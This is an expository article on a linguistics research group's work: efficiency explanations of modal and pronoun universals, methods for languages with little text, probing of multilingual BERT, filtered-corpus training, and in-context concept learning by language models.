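If the four meanings come up equally often and the hearer guesses among the meanings a word covers, speakers of either the first or the scrambled language succeed half the time, while speakers of the fully specific language always succeed.

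The Pareto frontier is the set of languages that no other language beats. One language beats another if it does at least as well on both measures and better on one. Both of the other languages beat the scrambled one, since the first is simpler at the same cost and the second is clearer at the same complexity. Neither of those two beats the other. A language with one word for necessity and two for possibility falls between them, with a complexity of 5 and a cost of 0.25, and is also on the frontier. An attractive feature of the hypothesis is that it leaves room for languages to differ while ruling out most conceivable languages.

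A real analysis has to specify two things that the simplified example leaves out. One is how often people need each meaning, since confusing two rare meanings does little harm. The other is whether the hearer is literal or pragmatic, and ULTK can model both. Suppose a language has one word for both kinds of necessity and another that covers all four meanings, and that speakers use the second only when the first doesn't fit. A literal hearer who hears the general word guesses among all four meanings. A pragmatic hearer reasons that the speaker would have used the specific word for necessity, and so guesses only between the two kinds of possibility. If the four meanings are equally common, the chance of a misunderstanding is 0.625 with the literal hearer and 0.5 with the pragmatic one.

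### Someone, anyone and must

Milica Denić, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik applied the analysis to indefinite pronouns, such as "someone", "anyone" and "no one". They presented the work at the conference Semantics and Linguistic Theory in August 2020 and published it in *Cognitive Science* in 2022. An English speaker can say "Someone called" whether or not they know who it was, while Russian has one pronoun for a person the speaker can identify and another for a person the speaker can't. The Russian distinction gives the hearer more information but requires an extra word. Denić and colleagues concluded that the pronoun systems of actual languages optimize this trade-off between simplicity and informativeness.

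For modals, Steinert-Threlkeld, Imel and Qingxia Guo proposed a universal that force and flavor are independent within a single word. If a modal can express certain forces and certain flavors, it can express every combination of them. English "must" has a fixed force and can take either flavor, while a modal in St'át'imcets, a Salish language of British Columbia, has a fixed flavor and can express either necessity or possibility. Both patterns fit this universal. The scrambled language doesn't, because its first word can express necessity and can be about evidence, but can't express necessity based on evidence.

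The language that breaks the universal is inefficient because it has words whose force and flavor depend on each other, and those words need longer definitions than words in which the two are independent. In the example, every language on the frontier obeys the universal, as long as each meaning has exactly one word. Imel and Steinert-Threlkeld made the general case in 2022, concluding that modal universals optimize the trade-off.

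Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik look for a correlation between a language's closeness to the frontier and the degree to which it has the universal property, not just for a few languages on the frontier. A graded measure is also useful if fieldworkers find an exception. One modal that expressed three of the four combinations would refute the universal as stated, but the looser claim that languages tend toward independence could still be true.

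However, the scrambled language is complex only because the definitions start from "necessity" and "possibility". If they started instead from basic terms for the two scrambled categories, keeping "rules" and "evidence", the scrambled language would score 2 and the language with words for necessity and possibility would score 8. So the result depends on the basic terms. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik raised this objection to explaining quantifier universals by the length of formulas, and it seems to count against this half of their program too.

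Force and flavor are arguably not arbitrary terms, since semanticists separated them long before anyone measured efficiency. If so, part of the explanation is how human minds divide up necessity and possibility, and communication explains only the rest. Choosing which words to compare also takes judgment. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik say that criteria for a category such as "indefinite pronoun" have to work across languages, and that they often include some words that don't belong and exclude others that do.

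The analysis also doesn't show how a language reaches the frontier, since speakers don't compare 115,975 vocabularies and choose a good one. Imel took up this problem in a 2023 paper on how efficient systems could evolve in signaling games. ULTK's documentation also refers to an analysis of "sim-max" games, in which an act that nearly fits the state earns a partial reward. These games suit areas like color, where mistaking one shade of green for another matters less than mistaking green for red. If simple learners in such games drift toward the frontier, the hypothesis doesn't have to assume that anyone aims for efficiency.

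### Languages with little text

The group's other main line of work addresses a more practical problem. Modern language technology is trained on huge amounts of text, which most of the world's languages don't have. UW Linguistics described this work in 2021 as a bonus of the research on language evolution, because the same methods could help a machine learn without labeled examples.

C.M. Downey did much of this work as a doctoral student advised by Gina-Anne Levow and Steinert-Threlkeld. Downey received a Presidential Dissertation Fellowship in 2023, according to the University of Washington's *Announcements*, and joined the University of Rochester's linguistics department in a tenure-track post the next year. Downey's dissertation was about adapting already trained models to endangered languages and others with few resources, according to the University of Rochester's *C.M. Downey joins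 the Linguistics Department as our newest tenure track faculty* (2024).

In an early project, published in 2022, Downey, Fei Xia, Levow and Steinert-Threlkeld worked on dividing text into words or other meaningful pieces. Spaces mark most word boundaries in English, but some writing systems don't use them, and in many languages a single long word can express what takes a sentence in English. A program could learn from text that linguists have already divided, but most languages have hardly any. Downey and colleagues' "masked segmental language model" has to find the pieces without such text.

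The basic idea is to consider every possible division at once. The string "thecat" has five places where a break could go, and so 2⁵ = 32 possible divisions. The model estimates how likely each piece is in its context and combines the estimates:

score of the text = sum, over all divisions, of (likelihood of piece 1 × likelihood of piece 2 × …)

Training raises the score of real text. A piece such as "the" appears often, so the model can raise the score by making it likely, and divisions that contain "the" then score higher than divisions that contain "hec". "Masked" means that the model guesses each hidden piece from the text on both sides of it. In a second 2022 paper, Downey and three other co-authors found that a model trained to divide text this way in several languages could transfer the skill to languages with extremely little text.

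The dissertation extends the same idea. A model trained only on one small language has too little text to learn from, while a model trained on a hundred languages has plenty, but most of it is unrelated to the language in question. Downey's compromise, "targeted multilinguality", is to continue training a large multilingual model on a chosen group of languages, such as a single family. Related languages share words and grammar, so text in one can partly make up for a lack of text in another.

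One obstacle is the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of pieces it cuts its input into. Most of the list comes from languages with a lot of text, so the model may split a word in a small language into meaningless fragments. Downey and Steinert-Threlkeld worked on adapting vocabularies to new languages with Nora Goldfine, then a master's student, and Terra Blevins, a doctoral student in computer science. Their paper won a best paper award at Multilingual Representation Learning, according to the University of Washington's *Department of Linguistics* report.

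The translation project goes back most directly to the dissertation. Translation systems usually learn from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages, but such pairs are scarce for small languages. A signaling game offers another source of information. The sender describes a picture, and the receiver has to pick it out from several. If one multilingual model plays the game in both languages, the pictures can connect the languages, because the model is rewarded for describing the same pictures with "dog" in English and its counterpart in Nepali.

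Players can, however, earn the reward without translating well. If only one of the pictures contains a dog, the word "dog" is enough to win, and the players learn nothing about how to translate the rest of the sentence. They could also win with a private code that no speaker of either language would understand. The urn players in the dissertation could settle on any convention that worked, but a translation system has to follow the conventions people already use, so it has to learn from ordinary text as well as from the game.

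## What has the group found about what language models learn?

The quantifier experiments used small networks to measure how hard a meaning is to learn. A language model learns far more than one meaning, and it is trained only to predict words, without being told which patterns to look for. The Seattle group has mostly wanted to know how much grammar such a model learns from this training, and whether it has to see examples of a rule to learn it.

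### Looking for grammar inside a model

A language model turns each word of a sentence into a long list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. Researchers use probing to find out what information these numbers contain. They freeze the model, collect its numbers for many words, and train a small classifier (the probe) to predict a property of each word from its numbers, such as whether the word is plural. The probe is deliberately simple, so if it succeeds, most of the computation needed to identify the property probably happened in the model.

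In *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021), Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld studied multilingual BERT, a 2018 model trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. Earlier studies often used a separate probe for each grammatical property, but their probe makes dozens of yes-or-no predictions about a word at once. For the Hebrew word for "she", it should predict yes for pronoun, third person, feminine and singular. For the feminine "they", it should predict yes for plural instead of singular, with the other predictions unchanged. They trained probes for Afrikaans, Croatian, Finnish, Hebrew, Korean, Spanish and Turkish, using only 800 sentences in each language.

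They scored the probes with a standard measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the probe's yes answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true yeses that it finds. The best probe for each language scored between 0.83 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

A probe could also get a good score by memorizing which words are plural, which would reveal nothing about the model. Shapiro and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every word had a random set of properties. Memorizing is the only way to do well on that task, and the probes did much worse on it. The largest gap between the two scores for each language ranged from 0.34 for Afrikaans to 0.69 for Korean. The gap was generally smaller for languages with more training words, which suggests that the probes memorized a little.

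For example, the probes detected some definite articles that are not visible in Hebrew spelling. "To the house" and "to a house" are spelled the same, because they differ only in an unwritten vowel. But if the phrase means "the house", any adjective describing the house has a visible "the" of its own. Among the hidden articles that the probe detected, 44.3 per cent had such an adjective, compared with 26.2 per cent of those it missed. The probe receives the numbers for only one word at a time, so the model must have included information from the adjective in the numbers for the word with the hidden article.

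They also tested the probes on six languages not used to train them. The probes identified nouns fairly well in all six, but did poorly on adjectives in Chinese and even worse in Tagalog and Yoruba. So the model seems to represent nouns, but not adjectives, similarly across languages.

The standard objection to probing is that a model may contain information it never uses. The control task doesn't address this objection, because it tests the probe and not the model. To answer it, Shapiro and colleagues would have had to change the information inside the model and see whether its predictions changed, or at least connect what the probe found with the model's outputs, but they did neither.

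Jaap Jumelet, then a doctoral student in Amsterdam, wrote another 2021 paper with Denić, Szymanik, Dieuwke Hupkes and Steinert-Threlkeld. They combined probes with tests of which sentences a model prefers, and argued that language models use monotonicity to decide where words like "any" and "ever" can go. English speakers say "Few students have ever complained" but not "Many students have ever complained". As a rule, "ever" needs an expression like "few" that keeps the sentence true when the second set (here, those who have complained) shrinks.

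### Taking a construction out of the training text

A model that judges a construction correctly may simply have seen thousands of examples of it. In 2024, Abhinav Patil, Jumelet, Steinert-Threlkeld and five co-authors published a way to rule this out, which they call filtered corpus training. (Seattle and Amsterdam are nine hours apart, and Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, remembers the online meetings fondly.)

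In the sentence "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", "themselves" refers to "adults", so "herself" would be wrong even though "Victoria" is the nearer noun. To test whether a model can learn this without seeing examples of such sentences, the researchers use a program to parse the training text, which is from Wikipedia, and remove every sentence in which a word like "themselves" refers to a subject containing a relative clause. Simpler sentences with "themselves" stay in. The researchers train a new model from scratch on the remaining text, then give it pairs of sentences that differ only in the relevant word. They count how often it assigns the higher probability to the correct sentence, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained on the full text.

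Patil and colleagues did this for fifteen constructions, with both Transformers and LSTMs. Removing the examples generally reduced accuracy only modestly, as Dai, Zhou and colleagues note in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). The Transformers were better than the LSTMs at predicting ordinary text, but both did about equally well on the pairs. So a network can get better at predicting text without getting better at extending grammar to cases it hasn't seen.

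A small drop means little, though, if the model never learned the rule. When Dai and colleagues rebuilt the Transformers and trained them on the full text, the models scored only 31 per cent on words like "ever" in questions, where guessing would score 50. Some of the filters are also narrower than the example above. They remove a construction only when it contains the words used in the test, so they show whether a model can extend a rule to new words, not whether it can learn the rule without examples.

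Patil and colleagues concluded that the models learn from indirect evidence, meaning sentences that don't contain the construction but still provide information about it. They did not identify those sentences, but Dai and colleagues at Yale looked for them with influence functions, which estimate how much a model's preference for the good sentences would change if a given training sentence counted slightly more. The calculation compares two small adjustments to the model's connections, one that would make the training sentence more probable and one that would strengthen the preference. If the adjustments point the same way, the sentence gets a high score.

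For each construction, they set aside the direct examples, removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences among the rest (about 2.5 per cent of the text) and retrained the model. Accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This happened for all fifteen constructions in each of five models, with a median extra drop of about 12 percentage points. One of the influential sentences for the "Victoria" example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has a subject and a matching "themselves" but no relative clause.

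That is typical. In the eleven constructions where they could measure it, the influential sentences met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones. The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than the random ones did. This supports the 2024 conclusion well, though nobody checked by hand how many direct examples had slipped past the filters.

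The new results also suggest that some of what the models learn is fragile. On "ever" and similar words after "only", the models scored 82 per cent with the full text, but removing the influential sentences lowered their score by 42 points more than removing random ones did.

### Could a child learn this way?

The question matters to linguists because of an argument called the poverty of the stimulus. Children master some rules for which they hear hardly any examples, so, the argument goes, they must be born with some knowledge of grammar. A model that learns such a rule without examples is evidence against this, but Wikipedia is not what children hear. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, used mainly transcribed speech and subtitles, along with simple written texts. Their collections of 10 to 50 million words match estimates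 of what a child has heard by the age of five. They then removed direct examples of four rules that feature in the argument. These are the percentages of pairs that the models got right:

| Rule, with a sentence that breaks it | Transformer, 10m words | LSTM, 10m words | Transformer, 50m words | LSTM, 50m words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what a question can ask about ("Who did he trust Jack after seeing?") | 68.2 | 74.7 | 72.2 | 82.9 |
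| Which verb moves in a yes/no question ("Is the man who tall is leaving?") | 55.7 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 45.8 |
| Who "himself" refers to ("The girl's dad likes herself") | 52.8 | 49.8 | 65.1 | 55.4 |
| When "want to" becomes "wanna" ("Who do you wanna laugh?") | 77.7 | 65.3 | 84.9 | 63.6 |

The Transformers were above chance on all four rules after only 10 million words, though only barely on "himself". This extends the 2024 finding to more child-like text. However, the two kinds of network did not do equally well this time. The LSTMs did better than the Transformers on the first rule and worse on the other three, and they ended up below chance on yes/no questions.

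Putting the direct examples back made no consistent difference. With 50 million words, the Transformers scored 62.1 on "himself" with the examples and 65.1 without them.

Children still learn much faster. They get about 80 per cent of yes/no questions right between the ages of four and a half and six, and about 89 per cent of sentences like those with "himself" by six and a half. The Transformers got only 73 per cent of the "himself" sentences right after training on 100 million words. Researchers test children differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Yang and colleagues conclude that innate grammar is not the only possible route to these rules, and that learning them as efficiently as a child does takes something their models lack.

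Steinert-Threlkeld's own follow-up is about word order. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". Across languages, adjectives tend to be closest to the noun, then numerals, then words like "these". About 82 per cent of the 576 languages in one survey fit this pattern. People learning an invented language also tend to use this order, even if they have only seen nouns with one modifier each.

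Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, put language models in a similar position. In a text of 100 million words, they replaced each sentence that had several modifiers on one noun with versions that kept only one of them. "These two dogs" would become "these dogs" and "two dogs". Models of three sizes, from smallest to largest, then preferred the usual order in 76, 73 and 70 per cent of 150 test pairs.

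Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld tested the obvious explanation, that a learner might keep strongly associated words together. Adjectives go with particular nouns more than numerals do ("fluffy" with "dogs", say), and associations in the training text followed the expected ranking. But they predicted the models' choices in only 52 to 54 per cent of cases, which is close to chance. The models' preference was also strongest for pairs like "these two" and weakest for pairs like "these fluffy", where people's preference is typically strongest.

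So the source of the preference is still unknown. The training text was otherwise normal English and may have contained other clues to the order. They suggest next probing the models for grammatical structure and checking whether what the probes find is related to the models' preferences. That would also partly answer the objection to probing.

### Learning "bnik" from twenty examples

Language models can also learn a new concept from examples in a prompt, without further training. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, by Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (December 2024), tests whether models learn simple concepts more easily this way. A prompt introduces a new word, "bnik", and gives twenty examples, half of them positive. In one, Alice has 10 of 15 apples, and the answer to whether she has "bnik of the apples" is yes. The model then has to answer for a new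 case.

A concept's complexity is the number of operators in its shortest formula. If *n* is the total number of apples and *x* is the number Alice has, some concepts come out as follows:

| Concept | Shortest formula | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 | *x* < 5 | 1 |
| Less than half | *x* < ½ × *n* | 2 |
| Between 5 and 10 | (*x* > 5) and (10 > *x*) | 3 |
| Less than a fifth or more than three quarters | (*x* < ⅕ × *n*) or (*x* > ¾ × *n*) | 5 |

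Wang and colleagues tested four models from the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families on 18 concepts at each of five levels of complexity, from one operator to five. Between the lowest and highest levels, the average accuracy of the largest model, Qwen2-72B, fell from 90 to 74 per cent, and that of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell from 83 to 66 per cent. The correlations between complexity and average accuracy were very strong, from −0.85 to −0.96, but each was calculated from only five averages, and the one for Qwen2-72B narrowly missed statistical significance.

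This may not be a preference for simplicity. With only twenty examples, two cut-off points are harder to locate than one, so accuracy might fall even for a learner that didn't favour short formulas. The count also depends on the choice of operators, as it did with quantifiers.

An experiment in *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) avoids the first problem by using examples that fit two rules equally well. Each example is a string of 0s and 1s with a label. Under the simple rule, the label is the first digit, and under the complex rule, it is the more common digit in three chosen positions. When both rules fit all the examples, GPT-4 applied the simple one to new cases. It could also learn the complex rule, since it used it when the simple one didn't fit. This is more direct evidence of a preference, but it covers only one pair of rules. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may behave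 differently.

Wang and colleagues adapted their title from a paper by Jacob Feldman, who showed in 2000 that the longer a concept's shortest formula is, the harder the concept is for people to learn. The models follow the same general trend. Wang and colleagues leave for later the question of whether the models learn at a similar rate to people or make similar mistakes.

### From models to people

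Steinert-Threlkeld and Popadich caution that, despite such similarities, language models "are not direct models of human language learners", since they differ from people in their input, their objectives, and how they process and represent language. But he thinks they are useful for testing claims about what learning requires. If a model with no built-in grammar comes to prefer "two fluffy dogs", strong innate constraints aren't necessary for that preference, though people might still have them.

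In their 2026 book, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik take the firmer position that, by default, as many properties of language as possible should be explained by pressures such as learning and communication, and a universal should be attributed to innate grammar only if no such explanation seems available. As with quantifiers, they find an explanation more convincing when it works with different kinds of network, since it is then more likely to apply to people. By that standard, the rules that only Yang and colleagues' Transformers learned are weaker evidence about children than those that both their Transformers and LSTMs learned.
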